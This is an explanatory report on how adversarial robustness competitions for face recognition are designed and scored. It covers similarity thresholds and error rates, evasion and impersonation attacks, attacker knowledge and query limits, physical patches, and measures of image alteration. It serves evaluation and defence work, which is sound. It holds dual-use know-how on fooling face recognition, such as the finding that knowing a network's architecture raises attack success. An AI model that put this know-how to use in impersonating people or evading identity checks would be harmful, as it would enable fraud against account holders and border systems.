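# Designing and scoring adversarial robustness competitions for face recognition

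## How face recognition decides, and what these competitions test

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and decides whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock, banks use it to approve payments, and border gates use it to check travellers against their passports. Someone can cause the neural networks inside this software to make errors by altering an image, often too slightly for a human viewer to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first showed this weakness in image-recognition networks in 2013, as Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra recount in *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020).

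Adversarial robustness competitions test this weakness in public. Entrants either alter face images to make a recognition system err, or build systems that withstand or detect such images. An organiser scores the entries under published rules. Knowing how a recognition system reaches its decision helps in judging those rules.

### From image to embedding

*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the steps that most current systems share. A detector finds the face in the picture. An alignment step then rotates and scales it so that the eyes fall in standard positions, and some systems also correct for pose or lighting. A neural network turns the result into a list of numbers, and a matcher compares that list with another. The early steps affect accuracy. Alignment alone raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a widely used network from 2015, from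 98.87% to 99.63%.

The list of numbers is called an embedding, or a descriptor by some organisers. In MCS 2018, one of the first competitions of this kind for faces, it held 512 numbers. Individual numbers need not correspond to anything a person could name, such as the width of the nose. Training adjusts the network until photographs of the same person give similar embeddings and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones, and all the later steps depend on that similarity.

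Write f(x) for the embedding of image x, scaled to length 1. The usual measure of similarity between two images is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, s = f(x₁) · f(x₂), which is 1 when the embeddings are identical and can fall as low as −1. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RobFR*, a software library for testing the robustness of face recognition models, use the squared distance between the embeddings instead:

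D = ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖² = 2 − 2s

D runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. D and s carry the same information, so declaring a match when D is below some cut-off, called the threshold, is equivalent to declaring one when s is above a corresponding threshold.

A threshold that suits one model may not suit another, so an organiser who scores attacks on several models has to set one for each. Yang and colleagues computed the optimal threshold for each of 15 models on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a public set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. As a squared distance, it was 1.159 for FaceNet, 1.432 for ArcFace and 1.683 for MobileNet, a lightweight network. These correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.42, 0.28 and 0.16. Two photographs with a similarity of 0.30 would therefore count as the same person for ArcFace and MobileNet but as different people for FaceNet.

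### Verification and identification

Verification compares two images, such as a photo of a traveller at the gate and the one in their passport, to determine whether they show the same person. Identification compares one image with a gallery of enrolled people to determine who it shows. In closed-set identification, everyone who can appear is already in the gallery, so the system can return the best match. In open-set identification, strangers can also appear, so the system needs a threshold for rejecting weak matches. Without one, it would identify every stranger as someone in the gallery.

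Identification is more prone to false matches than verification because it compares one face with many. If a system wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 pairs of different people, searching for a stranger in a gallery of 10,000 people produces at least one false match about 63% of the time. This assumes the comparisons are independent, which they are not when the gallery contains relatives.

The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge scored its recognition systems on verification, using pairs of images, while MLSec 2022 used identification among a closed set of ten people. Bunzel and Graner, who entered MLSec 2022, explain in *Face Pasting Attack* (2022) that an attack succeeded only if the system gave the target person the highest confidence of all ten and the image stayed similar enough to the original. That rule uses no similarity threshold between two faces, so the error rates in the next few paragraphs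 do not apply to it directly.

### The threshold and its two errors

At a given threshold, a verification system's false match rate (FMR) is the share of different-person pairs it accepts, and its false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of same-person pairs it rejects.

Consider ten invented pairs of photographs. Five pairs show the same person and have similarities of 0.82, 0.71, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.38, the last perhaps because one photograph is old and badly lit. The other five show different people and have similarities of 0.47, 0.33, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.05. The system accepts any pair whose similarity is above the threshold.

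| Threshold | Different-person pairs accepted | FMR | Same-person pairs rejected | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.47, 0.33 | 40% | none | 0% |
| 0.40 | 0.47 | 20% | 0.38 | 20% |
| 0.60 | none | 0% | 0.55, 0.38 | 40% |

Raising the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. No threshold eliminates both errors, because a pair showing different people scores 0.47, higher than a pair showing the same person, which scores 0.38. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. In this example, the EER is 20%.

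The EER is popular because it describes a system in one number and doesn't require agreement on a threshold, but few real systems run at that point. A bank would rather turn away some of its own customers than let in a stranger, so it sets a very low FMR and accepts the resulting FNMR. *Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems* (2026) gives ArcFace thresholds for fixed error rates. For a false accept rate (in practice much the same as FMR) of one in 1,000, the system accepts pairs at a distance below 0.76. The threshold falls to 0.69 for one in 10,000 and 0.62 for one in 100,000.

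### What an attack does to the scores

An evasion attack alters an image so that a person no longer matches their own record. In the example, with the threshold at 0.40, an attacker might alter one image in the same-person pair that scores 0.71 until the similarity drops to 0.29. The system then rejects two of the five same-person pairs, so FNMR rises from 20% to 40% while FMR stays the same.

An impersonation attack alters an image so that a person matches someone else's record. Suppose a second attacker raises the score of one different-person pair from 0.21 to 0.52. The system now accepts that pair, so FMR also rises from 20% to 40%. With both attacks in the data, the EER doubles to 40%, although the network and eight of the ten pairs are unchanged.

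Raising the similarity threshold makes impersonation harder and evasion easier. At 0.60, the impersonation would have failed because its similarity was only 0.52. To get the pair at 0.64 rejected, however, an attacker would need to lower its similarity by only 0.04, compared with 0.24 at a threshold of 0.40. The choice of threshold therefore partly determines the result. With the ArcFace figures, an altered image at a distance of 0.70 from its target succeeds under the one-in-1,000 setting but fails under the one-in-10,000 setting.

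Yang and colleagues note that impersonation is generally harder than evasion. An evasion attack can move the embedding anywhere far enough from the person's own record, while an impersonation attack has to bring it close to one particular record.

The terminology is inconsistent, and readers of contest rules will find several words for the same act. Yang and colleagues use "dodging" for what this report calls evasion, and Kilany and Mahfouz use "obfuscation". Vakhshiteh and colleagues use "evasion" for any attack on a finished system, as opposed to one that corrupts its training data, so their term also covers impersonation. The face track of MLSec, the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, had impersonation as its task despite the competition's name.

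### What the attacker can see

The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the model and can calculate how to change each pixel to move the embedding in the desired direction. With black-box access, the attacker does not know the model's internals. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) further divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker may send the model images and observe the output.

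The term "black box" covers quite different contests. In MCS 2018, the hidden model returned the whole embedding of any image an entrant submitted. In MLSec 2022, entrants received only two numbers, the confidence in the target person and the similarity to the original picture, but they could send unlimited queries, according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022). In the SAFAIR contest of 2021, attackers knew the training data and could use a model's gradients, but did not know which defence technique they faced, according to the rules in SPARTA's *SAFAIR AI Contest* (2021).

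An attacker without white-box access to the target can use white-box methods on a different model, called a surrogate. The surrogate may be a public network or one the attacker trains to imitate the target, as Milton (2018) did for MCS 2018 in *Evaluation of Momentum Diverse Input Iterative Fast Gradient Sign Method (M-DI2-FGSM)*. The attacker alters an image until it fools the surrogate, then tries it on the target. This often works because networks trained for the same job tend to make the same mistakes, a tendency called transfer.

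Transfer is unreliable, though. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of images that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Surrogate-based attacks also had mixed results at MLSec 2022. When Bunzel and Graner ran one as a comparison for their own method, the hidden system's confidence in the target person averaged only 0.0037, but the team that finished second built its attack on a surrogate, according to Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* (2022). Success may depend partly on how closely the surrogate resembles the hidden system. In experiments with *FACESEC*, a framework for evaluating the robustness of face recognition that covers five systems, accurate knowledge of a network's architecture helped a black-box attacker significantly more than knowledge of its training data. An organiser who announces the architecture but keeps the data secret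 has therefore probably revealed the more useful information.

Transfer also matters to defenders. In the 2025 challenge, the organisers made the attack images using an ArcFace surrogate, then ran every submitted system on them. A system can do well in such a test because its defence works, or because it differs enough from ArcFace that the images transfer badly.

### Why hold a competition

Someone who proposes a defence normally chooses the attacks used to test it. If the defence survives, it may be strong, or it may not have been tested against the right attack. Kurakin and colleagues organised their contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, on general photographs, because people could not tell which from published results. Likewise, a new attack may look powerful only because its author set up the opposing defence badly.

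Many attacks follow the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to each pixel. Some defences make those gradients useless while barely changing the model's decisions. The attack fails, and the defence looks robust until someone tries images made on a surrogate model or a method that needs no gradients. The chapter on the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, another contest on general images, attributes most failed attacks to trivial side effects of this sort. It draws a comparison with cryptography, where a cipher earns trust by surviving attacks designed specifically to break it.

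In a competition, people other than a defence's author attack it. Kurakin and colleagues concede that a competition is less conclusive than a mathematical proof. It also depends on how hard the entrants try, and the prizes have varied. MLSec 2022 offered up to $9,000, while each SAFAIR prize was a year's subscription to an online course platform, worth €100. Still, three months of attacks by rivals test a defence better than attacks by its author alone.

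### Three kinds of competition

In the simplest design, entrants attack a fixed system. MCS 2018 and the face track of MLSec 2022 both took this form. MCS 2018 was part of the Machines Can See summit (maremun, *GenAttackMCS2018*) and ran on CodaLab (2018), a platform for machine-learning contests. Under the MLSec rules, given in Adversa AI's *Hack facial recognition AI on the annual MLSec competition*, entrants had to try to make each of ten people pass for each of the other nine, 90 attacks in all. *Artificial Intelligence Security Competition (AISC)* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2022 competition that had a face recognition track alongside tracks on deepfakes and autonomous driving. Designs like these show how vulnerable a given system is to attack, but they don't test any defence other than the one the organiser installed.

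In the reverse design, the organiser fixes the attacks and entrants submit defences. Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, gave entrants images made with ten attack methods and kept back a private test set made with four, three of which were not among the ten. One track asked for detectors that tell altered images from clean ones, the other for recognition systems that keep working on altered images. The earlier worry still applies because the organiser picks the attacks, but it is milder because entrants don't know which attacks the test set uses.

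In the third design, entrants submit both attacks and defences, and the organiser runs the attacks against the defences. Kurakin and colleagues did this with general images in 2017, and SAFAIR did it with faces in 2021. This design comes closest to the cryptographer's test, but it takes the most work to run, and every score depends on who else entered.

| Competition | Year | Organiser | Task | Ranked by |
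|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS contest (general images) | 2017 | Google Brain | Submitted attacks against submitted defences | Attacks: share of defences' answers made wrong; defences: share of answers correct |
| MCS | 2018 | Machines Can See summit | Impersonation against a hidden model | A single score, lower is better |
| SAFAIR | 2021 | SPARTA, an EU research project | Submitted attacks against submitted defences, on identity and on facial attributes | Fall in accuracy |
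| MLSec, face track | 2022 | Adversa AI, CUJO AI, Microsoft, Robust Intelligence | Impersonation among ten people | Confidence in the target person |
| AISC, face track | 2022 | Zhongguancun Laboratory, Tsinghua University's AI institute, RealAI and a state cyber-emergency team | Attacks on face recognition | A separate ranking for the track |
| Adversarial Attack Challenge | 2025 | Youverse, University of Coimbra | Detecting altered images; recognising faces despite them | Detection: sum of ranks on four measures; recognition: a score combining EER and attack success rate |

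The table leaves out related contests on face anti-spoofing, where the attacker holds something up to the camera, such as a mask, instead of altering an image file. The Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has run a series of these contests since 2019, with editions on 3D masks and on surveillance cameras. The *Unified Physical-Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2024) lists the series.

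Organisers still use the attack format outside face recognition. A contest at the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference had entrants attack models for self-driving cars. According to the *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026), entrants first attacked a model they knew, and 21 teams advanced to a second phase in which their attacks had to transfer to a hidden model.

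## Choosing the task, the attacks and the test images

An organiser first decides what entrants must do, what they may know about the system and which photographs they work on. These decisions determine which real situations the result applies to. If entrants may send thousands of altered images to a system that recognises ten faces, the result has little bearing on a passport gate, where a traveller gets a few attempts with an officer nearby.

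*FACESEC* provides a convenient checklist for describing an attacker: the kind of alteration (the perturbation), the attacker's knowledge of the system, the goal, and the capability. Capability means whether the attacker has the time and money to alter every image separately or must reuse one alteration for many. The checklist applies to two of the contests as follows.

| Dimension | Options in *FACESEC* | MLSec 2022, face track | 2025 challenge |
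|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Faint noise over the whole image; simulated glasses or stickers; a simulated face mask | Any change that leaves the image similar enough to the original | Ten supplied methods and four hidden ones, all applied to image files |
| Knowledge | Nothing, the training data, the architecture, or both | Two numbers per query | Nothing about the entrants' systems |
| Goal | Evasion or impersonation | Impersonation | Both |
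| Capability | One alteration per image, or one shared by many images | One per image | One per image |

An organiser also has to decide the number of queries and the choice of photographs, neither of which is on the checklist. The checklist omits queries because *FACESEC* covers only attacks prepared offline on a surrogate model.

### Pairs of photographs or a closed list

Results on verification pairs are easier to apply to other systems than results on a closed list. The similarity of two photographs depends only on the photographs and the network, so an organiser can add pairs later without changing earlier scores. With a closed list, the system usually divides its confidence among everyone enrolled, so the same altered image may score differently once an eleventh person joins a list of ten. A closed list suits a contest about a small fixed group, such as the ten users of a face-login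 website in Adversa AI's scenario for MLSec 2022.

*FACESEC* includes both kinds of task. The closed list held 100 people. For verification, the researchers paired 100 frontal photographs from LFW with second photographs of the same people and set the threshold to give a false accept rate of one in 1,000. The table gives the share of evasion attacks that succeeded when the attacker knew nothing about the target.

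| Alteration | VGGFace, closed list | VGGFace, pairs | FaceNet, closed list | FaceNet, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise | 40% | 26% | 83% | 55% |
| Glasses | 23% | 79% | 13% | 54% |
| Stickers | 5% | 56% | 1% | 13% |
| Face mask | 26% | 67% | 30% | 62% |

The researchers conclude that verification systems are more vulnerable than those that identify a face from a closed list. That holds in six of the eight comparisons, but with faint noise the closed-list systems were more vulnerable for both networks. Part of the gap probably comes from the strict verification threshold and would shrink at a laxer one, because an attack on the closed list succeeds only if the altered photograph resembles one of 99 other people more than the person it shows, while in verification its similarity to that person only has to fall below the threshold.

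### Evasion or impersonation

An impersonation contest measures the risk that a stranger gets into someone's phone or bank account. Evasion matters most where the system is looking for someone, such as a terrorist trying to get past a security check, the example in *FACESEC*. Tremoço and colleagues give a different example, in which the system no longer recognises an authorised person and shuts them out. Evasion gains an attacker nothing at a gate that sends unmatched travellers to an officer. An organiser who includes evasion should therefore say what happens after a failed match.

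The organiser must also choose targets for impersonation. MLSec used all 90 ordered pairs of its ten people, so entrants could not pick the easy ones. Random pairs from a large collection would instead measure how likely an attacker is to succeed when they cannot choose whom to impersonate. A real attacker might look for the enrolled person who resembles them most, so an organiser can also pair each attacker with their closest match in the collection and report those pairs separately.

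In evasion tests, the system may fail to match some photographs before anyone alters them. In the earlier example with ten invented pairs, a threshold of 0.40 rejects the same-person pair at 0.38 without any attack. Counting that pair as a success would credit the attacker with the system's own mistake. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), on a contest with general photographs, describes a simple safeguard in which the organisers kept only images that the target models classified correctly. However, the result then covers only photographs that the system handles correctly without an attack. The safeguard is also harder to apply when entrants submit the recognition systems, because each system fails on different pairs.

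### What the attacker sees

The 2025 challenge is at the extreme where the attacker sees nothing of the target system, since Tremoço and colleagues made their attack images without using any response from the entrants' systems. Its scores therefore measure robustness to an attacker who gets one attempt, with no feedback beforehand.

An attacker may see only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt, as when trying to unlock a stranger's phone. The attacker learns very little from most attempts, because a small improvement leaves the decision unchanged. With a confidence score, as in MLSec 2022, the attacker can tell after every attempt whether the last change helped.

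MCS 2018 went further and returned the embedding. The winning team altered each image to bring its embedding close to those of the target's sample photographs (*Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, 2019). Results from such a contest apply to a service that returns embeddings to its customers, but they overstate the danger for a phone or a border gate, perhaps by a lot.

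Entrants may also know how the organiser built the system. *FACESEC* separates two parts of this knowledge, the training data and the architecture (the design of the network). The researchers attacked five networks with four kinds of alteration, giving 20 combinations for evasion on the closed list. An attacker who did not know the architecture used a combination of the other four networks as a surrogate. One who did not know the training data trained the surrogate on other photographs.

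Averaged over the 20 combinations, attacks succeeded about 29% of the time when the attacker had no knowledge, 33% with the training data alone, 63% with the architecture alone and over 98% with both. The gap between the training data and the architecture was widest for stickers on FaceNet, where the success rates were 1% and 92%. The training data helped more than the architecture in only one combination, faint noise on ArcFace50, a 50-layer network, where the rates were 90% and 81%. Each rate is based on 100 photographs, so that difference is nine photographs.

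Two details of the experiment probably exaggerate the finding. The attacker without the training data had other photographs of the same 100 people from the same collection, so the real data could add little. The closed-list networks also started from published pre-trained networks. If the researchers built the surrogates the same way, a surrogate with the right architecture also shared much of the target's pre-training. An organiser who wants a true black box should therefore keep both the architecture and the name of any pre-trained network secret.

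The same results show how a contest can be too hard or too easy to rank entrants. Stickers succeeded at most 5% of the time on the closed list when the attacker had no knowledge of the system, and at least 94% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge. With success rates this low or this high, entrants of quite different skill would get nearly the same score. An organiser can check for this beforehand by running a few known attacks under the proposed rules.

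### How many queries

MLSec 2022 set no limit on queries, but some entrants needed few. Adversa AI reports that the fourth-place entrant, who prepared his attack on a surrogate model, scored 89.98 out of 90 with only a few hundred queries, or a handful for each of the 90 pairs. The third-place team used about 200 queries per pair for its best score, but could succeed with about 7.7 per pair.

The third-placed team's figures imply roughly 18,000 queries over 90 pairs for the best score and 700 for bare success. A cap of 1,000 queries in total would still have shown that the system was easy to fool, but it would have prevented most of the refinement that separated the leaders. A cap of five per pair, similar to locking an account after five failures, might have changed that main finding. The right cap depends on how many failed attempts an attacker could make on the real system before someone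 noticed. An organiser without a particular system in mind could record the queries and report success at several limits.

Organisers can also keep entrants from tuning their attacks to one system by replacing it partway through. The ImageNet contest had 15,000 images. In the first stage, the organisers released 5,000 of them and let entrants test their methods against the target models. In the second stage, which lasted seven days, they added another 5,000 images and a new target model. Finalists then submitted their programs, and the organisers ran them on the last 5,000 images, which nobody outside had seen. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* reports that the scoring stayed the same when the target changed. A method that depended on quirks of the first model would therefore have done worse against the new one. A face contest could do the same, but the ranking would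 depend partly on how closely the two models resemble each other, so ideally the organiser would use more than one replacement.

### Image files or objects in front of a camera

Altering an image file is a realistic attack where people upload their own photographs, for instance to open a bank account or apply for a visa. At a gate or a door, the attacker controls only what the camera sees, and the alteration has to work after printing and under varying lighting and head angles. A contest for physical attacks is slow to run because someone has to make and photograph each object.

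*FACESEC* uses a compromise in which the researchers drew glasses, stickers and face masks onto digital images, restricting the alterations to things a person could make and wear. This is much faster than photographing real objects. It also makes the attack easier than it would be in reality, so the researchers treat the measured robustness as a lower bound. A system that withstands the simulated glasses should also withstand printed ones of the same design, but a high success rate in simulation doesn't show that the printed object would work.

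An organiser can't assume that results for one kind of alteration will hold for others. In one study, researchers retrained all five networks with a defence designed to stop attacks that use glasses, which trains the network on faces with a rectangle covered. Simulated masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five. On the fifth, FaceNet, the success rate for masks fell from 100% to 24%, but glasses and stickers still succeeded considerably more often.

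The attacker's capability matters more when the attack uses a physical object, since an attacker may want to print one design and use it many times. When 20 photographs had to share a single alteration, masks still fooled FaceNet 91% of the time, while the success rate of faint noise fell from 100% to 21%. A contest that allows a new alteration for every image would not show this difference, because both methods succeed every time under that rule.

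In the face track of AISC 2022, the leading teams attacked with patches, which change only one part of the image but can usually change it by any amount. The track used photographs from LFW and networks including MobileFaceNet, ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace. Patches resemble the stickers in *FACESEC*, which almost never worked on an unknown closed-list system but fooled VGGFace in 56% of verification pairs. The difficulty of a patch contest therefore depends heavily on the other choices, and a result like that of Dong and colleagues is hard to apply to a system that performs a different task or that attackers know less about.

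Many deployed systems also run an anti-spoofing check for masks and printed photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models* (2025) reports that these checks catch a substantial number of attack images that would fool the recogniser alone. A contest that tests only the recogniser therefore probably overstates the risk to the full system. Some organisers now combine the two problems. *UniAttackData Unified Physical Digital Attack Detection Challenge* (2025) describes a detection contest whose data include 14 physical and 40 digital attack types for each person, with 679,097 forged videos in all.

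### The data of the 2025 challenge

The 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge used only image files. It offered up to $3,500 in prizes for open-source solutions, according to Biometric Update's *IJCB's facial recognition adversarial attack challenge kicks off*. Its training photographs came from LFW and from CelebA, a public collection of over 200,000 celebrity pictures. The organisers removed duplicate identities and supplied the clean photographs alongside the altered versions. Entrants in the detection track received images labelled clean or adversarial, and those in the recognition track received lists of same-person and different-person pairs. All entrants also received the software used to make the attacks.

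Tremoço and colleagues chose the ten methods for variety. Some use a model's gradients and others search without them, some change a few pixels a lot and others change every pixel slightly, and several are designed specifically for transfer. But all the attack images were made with the same surrogate, ArcFace, which narrows the variety. A detector might learn to spot traces of ArcFace rather than of the attacks. A single surrogate may also understate the threat, since *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025) reports better transfer from a diverse set of surrogates. Making the hidden images on two or three unrelated networks, and reporting the results for each, would show how much the choice of surrogate matters.

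For the final test, the organisers used a private set of good-quality photographs, similar to those in visa applications. It held 11,000 same-person pairs and 100,000 different-person pairs. That is enough different-person pairs to measure a false match rate of one in 10,000, which would produce about ten errors, but too few to measure a rate of one in 100,000, where the expected number of errors is one.

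The organisers made 44,000 evasion attacks from these photographs with four methods, and 220,000 impersonation attacks with two. The evasion figure is four times 11,000, so each method presumably altered every same-person pair once. The impersonation figure does not match two methods applied to 100,000 pairs, which would give 200,000 attacks. It would match if each method used ten targets for each of 11,000 photographs, but the paper does not explain how the organisers chose the targets. If every attacked pair counted equally, impersonation would make up five-sixths of the score.

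### How new the hidden attacks were

A hidden test set shows whether a defence works on attacks its author did not prepare for, provided that the attacks are new. Tremoço and colleagues are inconsistent about how many of theirs are new. They count three unseen attacks in their list of contributions, but when they describe the test set they list four methods, call them all unseen and promise "genuinely novel and previously unencountered" threats. One of the four, PI-FGSM, also appears in their table of the ten supplied methods. They omit it when they sort the supplied methods into families in the text, but that leaves only nine, so the total of ten is right only if PI-FGSM is included.

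A second hidden method, SI-FGSM, was not in the supplied set, but similar methods were. SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM are both variants of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes pixels in the direction given by the model's gradients. So are five of the ten supplied methods. The table assumes that the organisers divided the attacks evenly among the methods.

| Hidden method | Relation to the supplied methods | Evasion attacks | Impersonation attacks |
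|---|---|---|---|
| PI-FGSM | Identical to one of them | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| SI-FGSM | Same family as five of them | 11,000 | 110,000 |
| Grid occlusion | Unrelated | 11,000 | None |
| Most-significant-bit changes | Unrelated | 11,000 | None |

On that assumption, 46% of the hidden attacks came from a method that entrants already had, and 8% came from unfamiliar kinds of methods. Every impersonation attack came from the familiar family. The challenge therefore provides no evidence of how the entries would handle a new kind of impersonation, which is probably the main worry for a bank or a border agency.

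Including a known method was defensible. The private photographs were new, so the PI-FGSM results show how well a defence carries over to new faces. Comparing them with the SI-FGSM results shows the effect of a modest change in method on the same faces. The organisers could have presented PI-FGSM as this sort of baseline, and a future organiser might also add an unfamiliar method to the impersonation attacks.

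### Attack or damaged image

Unlike the others, the two unfamiliar methods are easy to see. Grid occlusion draws black lines across the face. The other method changes the most significant bits of the pixel values. An ordinary image file stores each colour of each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and the top bit contributes 128, so changing it shifts the brightness by half the range. These two methods disrupted the recognition systems the most, and the grid was also the hardest of the four for the detectors. The challenge's main findings therefore depend on whether these methods count as attacks.

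The organisers, Tremoço and colleagues, say they wanted methods that either transfer well or "mimic different types of image degradation". They describe the grid as mimicking patterned gaps in the facial information, and the bit changes as mimicking direct corruption of the data.

There is a reasonable case for treating them as security tests anyway, though it depends on the corrupted photograph being accepted. Someone who applies for a second visa under another name wants the system to miss the first record, and any alteration that achieves this will do. If the software compares a corrupted photograph as usual and reports no match, that is a real weakness that takes no expertise to exploit. But a clerk would see the grid at once, and a basic quality check ought to reject the photograph. An applicant who could get such a picture past both could presumably submit a badly blurred one instead.

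Recognition researchers have studied the same kind of alteration without calling it an attack. *OCFR 2022* (Neto, Boutros and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest at an earlier edition of the same conference, whose stated subject was recognition under severe occlusion. The organisers digitally covered parts of faces and scored how well systems still recognised them. Three academic teams took part.

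One way to separate the two effects is to compare an attack with random damage of the same size. If faint noise computed on a surrogate model raises the error rate far more than random noise of equal strength, the extra errors come from computing the noise against a model. The grid is made without using any model or target, so its errors come from damage alone. It seems fairer to report them as damage errors, separately from those caused by gradient-based attacks.

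In the detection track, the distinction affects what entrants learn to build. The clean photographs in the private set were of good quality, so a detector that flagged every spoiled picture as an attack would not have been penalised. But some honest applicants to a real visa office send scratched or badly scanned photographs. An organiser who includes a grid among the attacks should include such photographs among the genuine images.

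## Limiting how far an image may be altered

Organisers require the altered image to stay close to the original. Without this limit, an entrant in an impersonation contest could submit a photograph of the target and get full marks when the system recognised it correctly. An entrant in an evasion contest could submit a picture of a stranger, which wouldn't match the original person's record.

The limit usually represents the scrutiny of a person who looks at the photograph. In a visa application, for example, the picture has to look like the applicant to the clerk while the software matches it to someone else. In Adversa AI's scenario for MLSec 2022, a website logs users in by face and nobody looks at the photograph, so a real attacker who had a photograph of a user could try uploading it unaltered. A limit still makes such a contest a technical challenge, but it doesn't correspond to any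 obstacle the attacker would face.

### Measuring the change

Write xᵢ for the original brightness of pixel i in a greyscale image, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and yᵢ for its altered brightness. The L-infinity size of a change is the largest change to any one pixel, while the L2 size combines the changes to all of them:

L∞ = max |yᵢ − xᵢ|

L2 = √( Σ (yᵢ − xᵢ)² )

Under an L-infinity limit of 8, often written as 8/255, no pixel may change by more than 8 levels. An L2 limit means little without the image size, because L2 grows with the number of pixels. Changing every pixel by 10 gives an L2 of 1,000 in an image of 100 × 100 pixels and 2,000 in one of 200 × 200.

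Two changes with the same L2 can look quite different. In a plain mid-grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, brightening every pixel by 2 gives an L2 of 200, and so does brightening a 10 × 10 square by 20. A viewer would struggle to see the uniform change but would probably notice the pale square. Their L-infinity values differ, at 2 and 20. For the same reason, a tight L-infinity limit rules out patches and stickers, so a contest that allows them has to limit their area instead.

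Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index (SSIM) because pixel-by-pixel error matches perceived quality poorly. SSIM compares small windows of the two images on their average brightness, their contrast and the pattern of light and dark. For windows A and B it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)(2σ_AB + C₂) / ((μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂))

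where μ is the mean, σ² the variance and σ_AB the covariance, which is high when the two windows get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants prevent division by zero. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) gives their usual values as C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.50 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.52. The standard version centres a window of 11 × 11 pixels on each pixel, gives more weight to the middle of the window, and averages the results over the whole image. Identical images score 1.

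Consider a grey patch of four pixels, with values of 100 and 110 in the top row and 120 and 130 in the bottom row. In the table, the patch is a single window with equal weights.

| Change | New values (top row; bottom row) | L-infinity | L2 | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten all four pixels by 10 | 110, 120; 130, 140 | 10 | 20 | 0.997 |
| Brighten the top row by 10, darken the bottom row by 10 | 110, 120; 110, 120 | 10 | 20 | 0.52 |
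| Brighten the last pixel by 20 | 100, 110; 120, 150 | 20 | 20 | 0.86 |

In the middle row of the table, the mean stays at 115, so the brightness part of the formula equals 1. The variance falls from 125 to 25 and the covariance is 25, which gives (2 × 25 + 58.52) / (125 + 25 + 58.52) = 0.52. The patch originally got lighter from top to bottom, and the change removes that shading. A slight overall brightening has the same L2 and L-infinity distances as this change.

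Wang and colleagues showed that images with the same L2 distance from an original can differ in SSIM. They distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of 210 and therefore the same L2. SSIM was 0.99 for shifted brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white specks, 0.71 for blurring and 0.69 for heavy compression.

Among other faults, SSIM exaggerates differences near black, which matters for faces. The formula gives a black area and one with a brightness of 2 out of 255 an SSIM of only 0.62, although a viewer could hardly tell them apart. In mid-grey the same difference leaves SSIM above 0.999. Invisible changes to black hair or a black background may therefore lower an entrant's SSIM more than equally invisible changes to a cheek.

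A bigger problem is that SSIM can miss changes in colour, because software often converts images to grey before computing it, and two quite different colours can have the same grey value. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using the index on colour images at all.

Averaging SSIM over the whole photograph hides local damage. Suppose an alteration covers a fifth of the picture, reduces SSIM there to 0.1 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average is still 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.82. An organiser can avoid this by measuring only the area around the face, but entrants can then alter the rest of the picture without penalty.

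### What viewers notice

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021), in *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, tested how well these measures predict what people see. They ran four evasion attacks on photographs from LFW and mixed the results with unaltered photographs. Eleven paid online workers looked at each image and judged whether it had been altered, and the majority answer was used. With the limit set to 16 for every attack, the majority was right 55% of the time for the SimBA attack, where guessing would give about 50%, and 95% of the time for the Square attack.

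Part of that gap arises because Square uses its whole allowance on every image, while SimBA stops once it succeeds. As a result, the average L2 was 11.6 for Square and 4.4 for SimBA. An organiser who publishes only the limit hides this difference. But the actual size of the alteration doesn't explain everything. The majority was right 82% of the time for an attack named NES at an average L2 of 9.1, but only 60% of the time for Square at 10.0. Each figure comes from 100 images, so chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 22 points.

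Replacing L2 with SSIM would not have helped much, because an SSIM-based measure rose almost in line with L2 in the same data. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues doubt that reporting both is worthwhile.

Attacks with the same L-infinity limit can differ in how visibly they alter an image. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that interpret pictures, each with a limit of 16. Ten people each saw 40 images, ten from each attack, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. These figures rank the attacks by how altered their images looked, but they don't measure how often people would notice the changes, because the researchers had altered all 40 images and told the participants that they had altered half.

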